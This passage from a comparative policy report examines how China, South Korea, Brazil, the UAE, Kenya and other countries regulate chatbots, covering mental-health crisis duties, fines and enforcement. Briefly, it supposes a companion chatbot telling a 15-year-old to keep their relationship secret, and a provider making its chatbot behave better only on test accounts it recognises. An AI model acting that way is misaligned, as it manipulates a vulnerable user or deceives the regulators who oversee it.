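Singapore's Ministry of Health has addressed chatbots explicitly, but only with advice. It told parliament in *Use of AI Chatbots for Counselling and Mental Health Support* (2026) that generative AI chatbots are generally not an appropriate replacement for a qualified provider and may cause harm in a serious crisis. It also considered tracking such use, or enforcing rules against it, impractical. The ministry prefers to promote alternatives that are also anonymous and easy to reach, such as the 1771 helpline. This is a sensible policy for a rich city-state,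 but it would be much harder to copy in a country with one or two mental health workers per 100,000 people.

Brazil's Federal Council of Psychology regulates psychologists who work through digital technology, under a 2024 resolution. The council can discipline a psychologist who hands patients over to a chatbot, but has no such power over a software company that employs no psychologists. Anvisa, the country's health regulator, excludes wellbeing apps from its rules on medical software.

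South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act took effect in January 2025, the same month the food and drug ministry published a guideline on medical devices that use generative AI. A company that wants to treat patients with a chatbot therefore has a clear route to approval. Counselling is much less regulated. The state certifies mental health specialists such as clinical psychologists, but many counsellors have only a private certificate, so it would be odd to hold a chatbot to a standard that human counsellors don't have to meet.

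| Country | Closest health rules | Do they address psychological advice from a general-purpose chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Digital Medical Products Act; guideline on generative AI devices | Only if the chatbot has a medical purpose |
| Singapore | Device rules; health ministry's statement of February 2026 | Yes, but only as advice to the public |
| India | Telemedicine Practice Guidelines | Only on platforms that connect patients with doctors |
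| Brazil | Anvisa's software rules; psychology council's 2024 resolution | Apparently not |
| Saudi Arabia | Food and drug authority's guidance on AI medical devices; licensing of practitioners | Only if the chatbot has a medical purpose |
| UAE | Federal mental health law; Dubai and Abu Dhabi policies on AI in health care | Apparently not |
| Kenya | Counsellors and Psychologists Act 2014; Digital Health Act 2023 | Apparently not |

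A 2014 Kenyan act requires counsellors and psychologists to register, and a Kenyan who opens a practice without registering can be prosecuted. A 2023 act covers electronic health services and health data. Both acts were written for clinics and practitioners, so a foreign company can offer a chatbot that counsels thousands of Kenyans without breaking either one, as long as the chatbot isn't presented as a health service.

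### China's crisis duties

China's companion chatbot rules impose duties that depend on the conversation and not on a medical purpose. City-Yuwa's translation of article 13 sets out two levels of response:

1. If the provider finds that a user has extreme mood swings, the chatbot must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
2. If a user clearly shows an extreme state that threatens life or health, such as attempting suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

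The second level also applies when someone is suffering a major financial loss. If a widow tells her companion chatbot that she is transferring her savings to a man she met online, the provider may have to contact her daughter.

Article 12 requires providers to ask every user in advance for necessary information such as age and a guardian or emergency contact. The rules do not mention calling an ambulance or the police, and they do not define "promptly" in minutes. If a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins.

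The December 2025 draft, as translated by Geopolitechs, would have required human operators to take over when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, and the provider to then contact a guardian or emergency contact. It would have required contact details at registration only from minors and elderly people. The final rules dropped the human takeover and extended the collection of contact details to everyone, so they rely less on the provider's staff and more on the user's family.

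A trained operator could ask questions, notice sarcasm and stay with the user until help arrived. But the draft did not require training, and an employee following a script might do worse than a good model. Some users would also stop talking when a stranger joined, especially if they had chosen a chatbot because no human was listening.

### False alarms

Contacting families is difficult mainly because few of a chatbot's users are in immediate danger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

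Suppose a companion app has 100,000 weekly users and the same rate applies, so 150 of them are at risk. Its software detects 90% of these users and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, which would be very good performance. It would find 135 of the people at risk and miss 15, but it would also flag about 1,000 people who are not at risk, such as a novelist working on a sad chapter or a student who writes that they are "dying" of embarrassment. Roughly seven out of eight alarms would be false. If the app contacted a relative each time, about a thousand families a week would receive a frightening call about someone who was not at risk.

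Detection can look easier in helpline studies than in apps because a far larger share of the calls come from people at risk. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on transcripts in Levantine Arabic. The best Arabic model scored 90.61 out of 100 for separating high-risk calls from the others, which means it would rank a random high-risk call above a random other call about 91% of the time. But 52.3% of the 373 calls available for the broader at-risk task came from people at risk. The same model would raise far more false alarms for each real one in an app where that share was 0.15%.

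Human reviewers could filter out many of these mistakes before anyone phoned a family. In the example, they would have to check nearly seven conversations an hour. At half an hour each, that would require three or four people on duty at all times. The final rules allow a provider to use reviewers but don't explicitly require it, so a small company that can't afford them may leave the decision to software.

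### Privacy and the wrong emergency contact

A provider can recognise a user in danger only by analysing what users write. Chesterman points out that a system may infer from tone and recurring themes that someone is lonely or depressed, even if they never say so, and argues that privacy law should regulate such inferences as well as data collection. China's rules require providers to protect privacy while identifying risks, but do not specify how long a provider may keep a record that a user seemed suicidal.

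The rules are also unclear about what the provider may tell the emergency contact. The duty to contact that person presumably justifies some exception to the ban on sharing chat data without consent. In most cases, a message such as "Your brother may be in danger, please call him now" would be enough, while sending the whole conversation could reveal an affair, a debt or the user's sexual orientation.

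Article 13 makes no exception for users whose registered contact is a danger to them, such as a woman whose husband began to hit her after she registered him, or a 17-year-old whose guardian is a father he fears. A user who foresees this problem may enter a false number, which leaves the provider with nobody to call.

Fear of the consequences also keeps people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 American therapy clients in 2020 why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapists. About 70% cited practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospital treatment. Chatbot users could also hide suicidal thoughts once they learn that certain words trigger a phone call. In some countries the consequences have included prosecution. Attempted suicide was a crime in Kenya, for example, until the High Court struck down the offence in January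 2025.

A better rule would let users choose a relative, a friend or a crisis service as their contact, and change that choice at any time. The chatbot would have to ask the user before contacting anyone, unless the danger was immediate, and would share only what the contact needs to help. Users who have nobody they trust could name a helpline, if it is willing to make such calls.

### A message at two in the morning

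Suppose a 34-year-old man has been using Lotus to write job applications. At 2 a.m. he tells it that life is not worth living, but he doesn't mention a plan.

A chatbot that responds well would take him seriously and ask directly whether he is thinking of killing himself. Research has not found that asking makes suicide more likely. The chatbot would also give him a local helpline number, encourage him to contact someone he trusts, and keep talking with him. No law in the six countries below fully describes such a response.

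In China, article 13 doesn't apply to Lotus because it is a general-purpose chatbot. The general rules on generative AI still forbid it to endanger anyone's physical or mental health, so it could not encourage him. If he wrote instead to Mai, its companion character, the crisis duties would apply. His message would probably fall under the first level, which requires calming words and encouragement to seek help. If he then wrote that he intended to die that night, the provider would have to intervene and contact the person he had named.

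South Korea's AI Basic Act doesn't require chatbot providers to act when a user is in crisis. A suicide prevention law bans spreading information online that encourages suicide or explains methods, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's private reply counts as spreading it. The same law lets rescue services obtain data from online companies to find a person who has said they intend to kill themselves. Somebody has to alert the rescue services first, which may not happen if the person has told only a chatbot.

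Brazil requires hospitals and schools to report self-harm and attempted suicide to the authorities, but this duty does not cover chatbots. Its child protection statute does not protect adults. In India, Brazil and Kenya, helping or encouraging someone to commit suicide is a crime, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that a company intended to do so. Civil law may provide compensation afterwards, as the section on liability describes.

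| Country | Must Lotus disclose that it is AI? | Must it encourage him to seek help? | Must the provider alert anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Only if Lotus is a companion chatbot | Only if it is a companion chatbot and he is clearly in danger |
| South Korea | Yes | No specific duty | No, but rescue services can request data |
| India | No specific duty for text | No specific duty | No specific duty |
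| Brazil | No specific duty; the pending AI bill would add one | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| UAE | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Kenya | No specific duty; the stalled AI bill would add one | No specific duty | No specific duty |

Most large providers train their chatbots to offer a helpline whether or not the law requires it. The table shows the legal consequences if one of them stopped, or if a small company never started. Even in China, the man's protection depends on whether he messaged Lotus or Mai.

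### Strict limits and the loss of support

Some evidence supports strict limits. In AXA's survey, 28% of people who used AI for their mental health said some of its recommendations had led them to harmful behaviour, and 42% almost always followed its advice. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as harmful, but even a much lower figure would be alarming for a medicine. Yang mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users in which companions eased loneliness, but long-term use was linked to more anxiety and depression. That link may also arise because anxious people keep using companions for longer.

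A 2025 trial at Dartmouth College showed that a chatbot can also help some people. In the trial, 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either used Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, or went on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen more among the Therabot users. Researchers had trained Therabot on therapy dialogues and monitored its messages, so the trial provides little evidence about unsupervised general-purpose chatbots.

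*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) gathered accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. They said they did so because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening others. Mental health experts interviewed for the study considered contact with other people essential in a crisis, and thought a chatbot should help users prepare for that contact. People who had a bad experience may have been less likely to take part, and the study could not include anyone who died.

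Limits on chatbots differ greatly in how much help they take away from people who use them for mental health support. These users lose almost nothing from a ban on calling a chatbot a therapist, or on claiming without approval that it treats depression. A ban on discussing suicidal thoughts would make the chatbot turn away a user who has them at 2 a.m. Harsh liability could have the same effect without any ban, because the easiest way for a provider to avoid blame is to program the chatbot to give a phone number and end the conversation. If the local helpline is closed or busy, the user then gets no help.

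There is therefore a stronger case for setting minimum duties for all consumer chatbots than for keeping them out of mental health. Chatbots should recognise obvious danger, never encourage it, keep talking to the user and give a working local helpline number. These duties should apply whether or not the service is a companion, since people confide in whichever chatbot is already open. They would also be fairly easy to meet, because the better models already do most of this in English.

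Regulators should be more cautious about compulsory calls to relatives. Nobody has yet published evidence that China's contact rule saves lives, and mistaken calls affect people who may have had good reasons to talk to a chatbot. Regulators should first look at how well chatbots handle crises in local languages. A health ministry could ask each large provider for its crisis test results in the languages the country's citizens speak, and a provider that had tested only in English would have to say so.

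## Whether regulators can enforce the rules

A duty to give suicidal users a working helpline number does little to protect them if providers can ignore it without consequences. To enforce the duty, someone first has to notice a breach. The regulator then has to identify the company responsible, get it to respond, impose a penalty serious enough to matter, and check that the company has fixed the fault.

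Suppose Mai, the companion character from the section on registration, tells a 15-year-old girl in São Paulo to keep their relationship secret. The girl is unlikely to report this, and her parents may never see it. If they do see it and report it, the Brazilian regulator has to get an answer from a twelve-person company in Singapore. Any fine has to exceed what the company saves by skipping age checks. A few weeks later, someone has to open a new account posing as a teenager and check whether Mai still does this.

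### South Korea's year without fines

The largest fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), and few breaches lead straight to a fine. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the ministry can fine an operator for failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, or a large foreign company for not appointing a local representative. A missing label leads only to a corrective order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that the same applies to the safety duties for high-impact systems, and that the ministry can fine an operator only if it ignores the order. A company could therefore leave labels off its videos for months and avoid a fine by adding them once ordered to.

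South Korea's science ministry is holding back most of its enforcement powers for at least a year from 22 January 2026. Sources disagree about which ones. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) mentions only fines, while the International Trade Administration also includes investigations.

The ministry's announcements explain the disagreement. In October 2025 the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that he was considering a grace period for investigations, according to The Asia Business Daily. A November press release from the Ministry of Science and ICT promised one only for fines. The final announcement in January covered both investigations and fines. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry would investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, and MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law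 to go into full force as planned* (2026) summarises the official statement the same way.

Corrective orders are also suspended during the grace period, according to Shin & Kim. Article 40, titled "Fact-finding investigations" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), provides the power to issue them. A missing label leads only to a corrective order, so an operator that omits the label then faces almost no risk under the act.

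The exception is for serious social problems, such as deaths or human rights violations. A chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide would probably qualify, and an app that undresses classmates in photographs might. An unlabelled advertisement with a fake singer almost certainly would not. In cases it investigates, the ministry could still order a company to suspend its service, which would usually cost far more than 30 million won.

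In the meantime, the ministry is advising companies. Its help desk handled 552 consultations in about ten weeks, 290 of them online, according to Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk*. 조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the online total had reached 461 by late September, including 212 consultations about the transparency duties. Online questions had therefore fallen from about 29 a week to about seven. The drop did not mean that the rules had become clear, because companies were still confused about labels and high-impact systems. Some may have lost interest because no fines were coming.

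The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Because the minimum grace period ends on 22 January, fines could begin before companies see the new criteria. The ministry could avoid this by extending the period, which Jie (2026) mentioned as a possibility in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

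The ministry's spending plans suggest that safety is a low priority. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 but less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference. Some gap is unavoidable because data centres cost far more than inspectors, but safety and trust spending is also only about 0.3% of the ministry's budget.

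Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that only the country's privacy law can regulate AI effectively. The privacy regulator does have a better record. The law has long allowed it to fine companies up to 3% of their revenue, and in 2022 it fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its chatbot in South Korea on the regulator's recommendation. The company had by then appointed a local representative and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek made changes. But privacy law would not help people deceived by an unlabelled video of an invented bank collapse, because the video doesn't misuse anyone's data.

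### What the maximum fines cost a company

A foreign company needs a Korean representative once its annual AI revenue reaches 10 billion won (about $6.6 million). The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or 0.3% of that revenue. A company with annual revenue of 10 billion won earns the amount of the fine in about 26 hours, and one with 1 trillion won earns it in 16 minutes.

The table shows the maximum fine the smaller provider could face in each of four countries, assuming that all its revenue comes from that country and that this is its first offence.

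| Country and breach | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, no advance notice that a service uses AI | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 0.3% |
| UAE, false news | AED 100,000 (about $27,000) | 0.4% |
| China, breach of the companion rules that endangers life or health and causes harm | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | 0.5% |
| UAE, disrespect for the system of governance | AED 500,000 (about $136,000) | 2% |
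| Brazil, breach of the child protection statute | 10% of revenue in Brazil (about $660,000) | 10% |

A company deciding whether to obey will also consider how likely the regulator is to catch it. If a regulator finds one breach in ten, a company that breaks the rule loses a tenth of the fine on average. For this provider, that is 0.03% of revenue in South Korea and 1% in Brazil. Complying could easily cost more than 0.03% of revenue. Brazil's fines should deter companies better, but only if its regulator imposes them.

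### Brazil's large fines and late start

Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA Digital) allows fines of up to 10% of a corporate group's revenue in the country. If the group has no revenue there, the fine is 10 to 1,000 reais per registered user. The statute also caps fines at 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether the cap applies to both types of fine. For a group that earns 5 billion reais a year in Brazil, the maximum would be 50 million reais if the cap applies and 500 million if it doesn't. A court can also suspend or ban a service.

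Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, imposed only one fine in its first five years, on a small company, as Santiago (2026) reports in *Brazil child online safety law creates new way to fine tech giants*. The company, Telekall Infoservice, had to pay 14,400 reais (about $3,000) in 2023. The agency has been more effective when it could threaten daily fines. In 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day, and Meta changed its practices within two months.

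Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, became a full regulatory agency in February 2026. In April it had about 200 employees, and its president expected to add 700 that year (Santiago, 2026, *Brazil data agency head expects compliance over child online safety law*). It was already monitoring 37 technology companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The ANPD's president also expects it to take on AI regulation, so the new employees may not all work on child protection.

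ANPD's *ECA Digital* (2026) divides the monitoring of age checks into two phases. The first began in March 2026 with app stores and operating systems, because a few companies control access to thousands of services. Apple, Google and Microsoft had until July to submit documents on how their systems check ages. The second phase, planned to start in August, extends monitoring to other companies according to risk. The agency planned to update its rules on sanctions from November and to begin enforcement in January 2027.

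Officials at Brazil's ANPD confirmed in April that stricter enforcement was unlikely before 2027 (Santiago, 2026, *Brazil's ANPD unlikely to enforce ECA Digital violations until 2027*). The agency can still act earlier on complaints or on breaches that pose a high risk to children.

A gradual start is reasonable for age checks, since companies were still waiting for final guidelines when the law took effect. It would be much harder to defend for a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children, because the provider can switch the chatbot off the same day.

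On 1 June the agency also opened a channel on its website for reporting breaches, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority launched complaints channel for violations of Digital Statute* (2026). The girl's parents could use it to report Mai, but only if they had seen the messages.

### China's stronger penalties

Fines under China's companion rules are low and come after other penalties. According to Latham & Watkins, regulators can first warn or publicly criticise a provider, order it to fix the problem by a deadline, and stop it from registering new users. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan when the breach endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

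The order to suspend the service matters far more than the fine. The provider in the table earns about $18,000 a day, so within two days a suspension costs it more than the maximum fine. If an app store also removes the app, the provider loses new users even after the suspension ends.

These penalties apply only when other laws do not set their own. A companion app that trained a model on users' private medical information without consent could be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue under the Personal Information Protection Law. Chinese regulators have used their larger powers, fining the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2022 for data violations.

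In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items and punished 3,700 accounts. In February 2026 it said it had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a crackdown on unlabelled AI content.

These figures show that officials can act on a scale no other country in this comparison has matched, but not how many unlabelled items remained online, how many removals were mistaken or how many accounts reappeared under new names. A campaign also gives companies a reason to follow the rules while it lasts. The four-month campaign to protect minors that began in July has probably helped to enforce the new companion rules, but nobody can yet know what will happen when it ends.

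Chinese regulators can check whether providers have fixed problems through yearly reviews of safety reports. After a security incident, they can summon the provider's legal representative, and the provider must then correct the problem and cooperate with inspections. But an inspector reading a report may miss problems that a user would see. Journalists who used companion apps after the rules took effect still found sexualised characters on one and a complaints line that did not work on another.

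### The UAE's penalty tables

The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* (2025) lists 36 breaches of media law and the fines for them.

In the UAE, running a media business without a licence carries a fine of AED 10,000 (about $2,700) the first time. If the owner does not fix this within 30 days, the fine is AED 40,000 and the authorities close the business until it complies. Someone who posts media content on social media without a permit gets a written warning, then a fine of AED 20,000, then a fine of AED 50,000.

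For breaches of the content standards, the fine depends on how serious the regulator considers the breach.

| Breach | Lowest fine (AED) | Highest fine (AED) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespect for religious beliefs | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Disrespect for the system of governance, its symbols or institutions | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Disregard for privacy | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| False news or forged material | 10,000 | 100,000 |
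| Failure to respect children's rights | 5,000 | 50,000 |

In the UAE, the lowest fine for disrespecting the state is the same as the highest for violating children's rights. The regulator can double a fine if the offender repeats the breach within a year. It can also close an outlet for up to six months or permanently, according to Al Shouk in *UAE reveals new media rules with fines of up to Dh2 million*.

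The resolution sets four degrees of severity but does not define them. A committee of three to seven media specialists considers the content's media, economic, political and social impact. If someone posts a respectful, clearly labelled AI portrait of a minister without official approval, the committee could treat it as visual content published without permission, which costs AED 20,000, or as disrespect for a national symbol, which could cost AED 500,000. The creator has 15 days to file an objection with the authority that imposed the penalty. If the authority does not reply within 15 days, the objection fails.

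The UAE's regulator can easily identify and punish influencers because their posts are public, it already knows who they are from the permit system, and it can take away their right to advertise. Ata (2026) reports in *UAE takes legal action against two over offensive livestream* that in August 2026 the regulator took legal action against two people over a livestream it considered disrespectful to the country's heritage and identity, and suspended one person's advertising permit for three months. Someone who lives on advertising could lose more money from a three-month suspension than from a fine.

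Private chatbot conversations are much harder for the UAE's regulator to monitor than published media. In 2025 it announced an AI platform to inspect books, films and artworks before release and to report false information and fake advertisements. A chatbot writes its reply only when a user asks for it, so nobody can submit the reply for inspection beforehand.

### Vietnam, India and three African countries

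Vietnam's AI law leaves the size of fines to government decrees, and fines under other Vietnamese laws suggest a wide range. A 2020 decree set a fine of 10 million to 20 million dong (about $380 to $760) for organisations that share false information on social media. The data protection law in force since January 2026 allows fines of up to 3 billion dong (about $114,000) for most violations, and up to 5% of revenue for unlawfully sending data abroad. The ministry's power to suspend an AI system is probably a greater threat than fines. However, the ministry cannot yet use all of its powers against older systems, which have until March or September 2027 to comply.

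India's platform rules have no scale of fines. A platform that breaks them can lose its safe harbour, but the parliamentary committee described in the section on removal orders found that officials had not acted against any platform. The government came close in 2021, when it told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its safe harbour by failing to appoint the compliance staff the rules require. Twitter then appointed them, and no court appears to have decided whether the government was right.

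This shows that the threat can work on a company with staff in India. Large platforms must employ a compliance officer who lives in the country and whom prosecutors can charge personally. That gives the government leverage over the company, but it also makes the officer less likely to resist a doubtful removal order. India will have a stronger financial penalty from May 2027, when the main duties in its data protection law take effect and carry fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (about $28 million).

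Nigeria has shown that an African regulator can impose a serious penalty on a foreign company under general law. In July 2024 its consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over WhatsApp's data practices, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. A government with a smaller market might have given in.

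Kenya's data protection commissioner can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of its turnover, whichever is lower. For the provider with $6.6 million in revenue, the maximum fine is about 0.6% of revenue. The commission that hears complaints against Kenyan media can fine an outlet only 500,000 shillings (about $3,900), so a large broadcaster could afford to ignore the country's AI disclosure rule.

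A court can order a company to correct a violation and have a regulator check that it does. Kenya's High Court did this in May 2025, when it ordered Worldcoin, a project that had scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days under the data protection commissioner's supervision. A similar order could require a chatbot provider to prove that it had withdrawn a harmful character.

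South Africa's Information Regulator can fine an organisation up to 10 million rand (roughly $600,000). Its first fine, in July 2023, was 5 million rand against the justice department for ignoring an enforcement notice about its data security. The fine suggests the regulator has some independence from government, but a foreign company would be harder to pursue.

### Providers with no local office

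A government can seldom collect a fine from a company that has no office, staff or money in the country, because foreign courts rarely enforce another state's penalties. The usual solution is to make the company appoint a local representative. South Korea requires this mainly of large companies, and the representative's tasks are limited. According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits safety results for the largest AI models, asks the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures required for high-impact systems. None of these tasks involves missing labels or companion chatbots that manipulate their users.

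Brazil's child protection statute is better designed for enforcement against foreign companies. It requires providers to keep a legal representative in the country who can receive official notices, and it makes a foreign company's Brazilian branch or subsidiary jointly liable for the company's fines.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has shown that blocking a platform can force it to comply. The court blocked X on 30 August 2024, after the company had closed its Brazilian office and had no representative in the country. X returned on 8 October, after appointing one and paying 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines. The block worked because X wanted its millions of Brazilian users back. It also cut those users off from lawful posts for more than five weeks, starting about a month before local elections.

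Blocking a small service does less harm to lawful speech than blocking a large one, but it also puts less pressure on the owner. A companion chatbot website run by two people abroad may have 3,000 users in Brazil and thousands more elsewhere. If Brazil blocks it, the owners can register a new address the same evening, and users can still reach the old one through a VPN.

Regulators can reach many small providers through larger companies. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country, and payment companies can refuse to process its subscriptions. The ANPD's decision to start with app stores therefore makes sense. For the same reason, China's app store checks may matter more to a foreign companion app than the country's companion rules, which may not cover it. China's general rules on generative AI let the CAC have a foreign service blocked if the service breaks Chinese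 law.

Free chatbots that run in a browser do not need an app store or a payment company, so they are likely to remain the hardest to control. A teenager who cannot get past the age check on a well-run app may end up using one of them.

### Conversations regulators cannot see

Anyone can check a public video for a missing label, but if Lotus gives a suicidal user dangerous advice, only the user and perhaps the provider will know. In the AlienChat case, police could read thousands of private chats because they were investigating a crime. Regulators should not have the same access for routine checks, given what people confide in chatbots.

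A regulator can instead create test accounts and hold its own conversations with a chatbot. This respects users' privacy and shows how the product behaves in practice, but finding rare failures takes many tests. Suppose a chatbot responds dangerously in one out of every 200 conversations about suicide. A regulator that holds 100 test conversations has a 61% chance of seeing no failures (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). It needs about 600 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

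Even a failure rate of one in 200 conversations matters. The companion app in the section on mental health had 150 users at risk each week. If each of them had one conversation about suicide a week, the app would give about 39 dangerous replies a year at that rate.

Software can hold 600 conversations cheaply, so the number need not be a problem. Imitating a user who has talked to Mai every night for a year is harder, but it matters because the danger may come from what the character remembers. A regulator could keep some test accounts running for months, with different ages, languages and problems. It would also have to keep them secret, because a provider that recognised them could make its chatbot behave better on them.

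The provider's own records can fill part of the gap. A regulator could ask how many conversations the provider's software flagged as dangerous, how often the chatbot gave a helpline number, and what the company changed after each serious complaint. Providers could supply this information without handing over any conversations. An independent auditor could then check the figures against a small, anonymised sample. A company that detects more dangerous conversations will report more of them, so regulators should not treat a high number as proof of a bad product.

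A provider can correct the exact sentence in a complaint within an hour while the chatbot still gives the same advice in other words. To check a repair, the regulator should therefore repeat the test with new wording, and again after the next model update.

### Selective enforcement against critics

No regulator can pursue every breach, so each has to choose its cases. The ANPD started with app stores and published its reasons, so companies and citizens can examine and criticise them. Selective enforcement becomes dangerous when the rules are vague, the penalties are severe and officials do not have to explain their choices.

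The UAE's rules carry this risk. Several known cases concern criticism, security or national identity. Besides the livestream case, Gulf News has reported the arrests of ten people over videos of interceptions and fake AI clips, and of 25 people over misleading posts about defence and military acts. Some of those posts may have caused danger, since a fake video of an attack can start a panic. But the same powers would let officials punish an accurate video that embarrassed the armed forces. The authority's description of the August livestream, as Ata reports it, omits what the two people said, so readers cannot judge whether the penalty was fair.

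Kenya's use of a cybercrime law against people who posted AI images of the president raises similar doubts. An acquittal does not fully undo the harm, because the accused may already have spent months preparing a defence and paying a lawyer.

Higher fines would make this problem worse wherever the government controls the regulator. A fine of 10% of revenue can discipline a careless chatbot provider but can also bankrupt an independent news site. Legislators could limit this risk by reserving the largest fines for harm to users, such as exposing children to sexual content, and by letting an independent court hear appeals before anyone has to pay.

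Outsiders could also test for bias if regulators published every decision with the content involved, the rule applied and the reasons. The UAE's approval rule for AI images of public figures would be a good test case because it covers both flattering and mocking images. If the published decisions showed penalties only for mocking images, the regulator would have to explain why.
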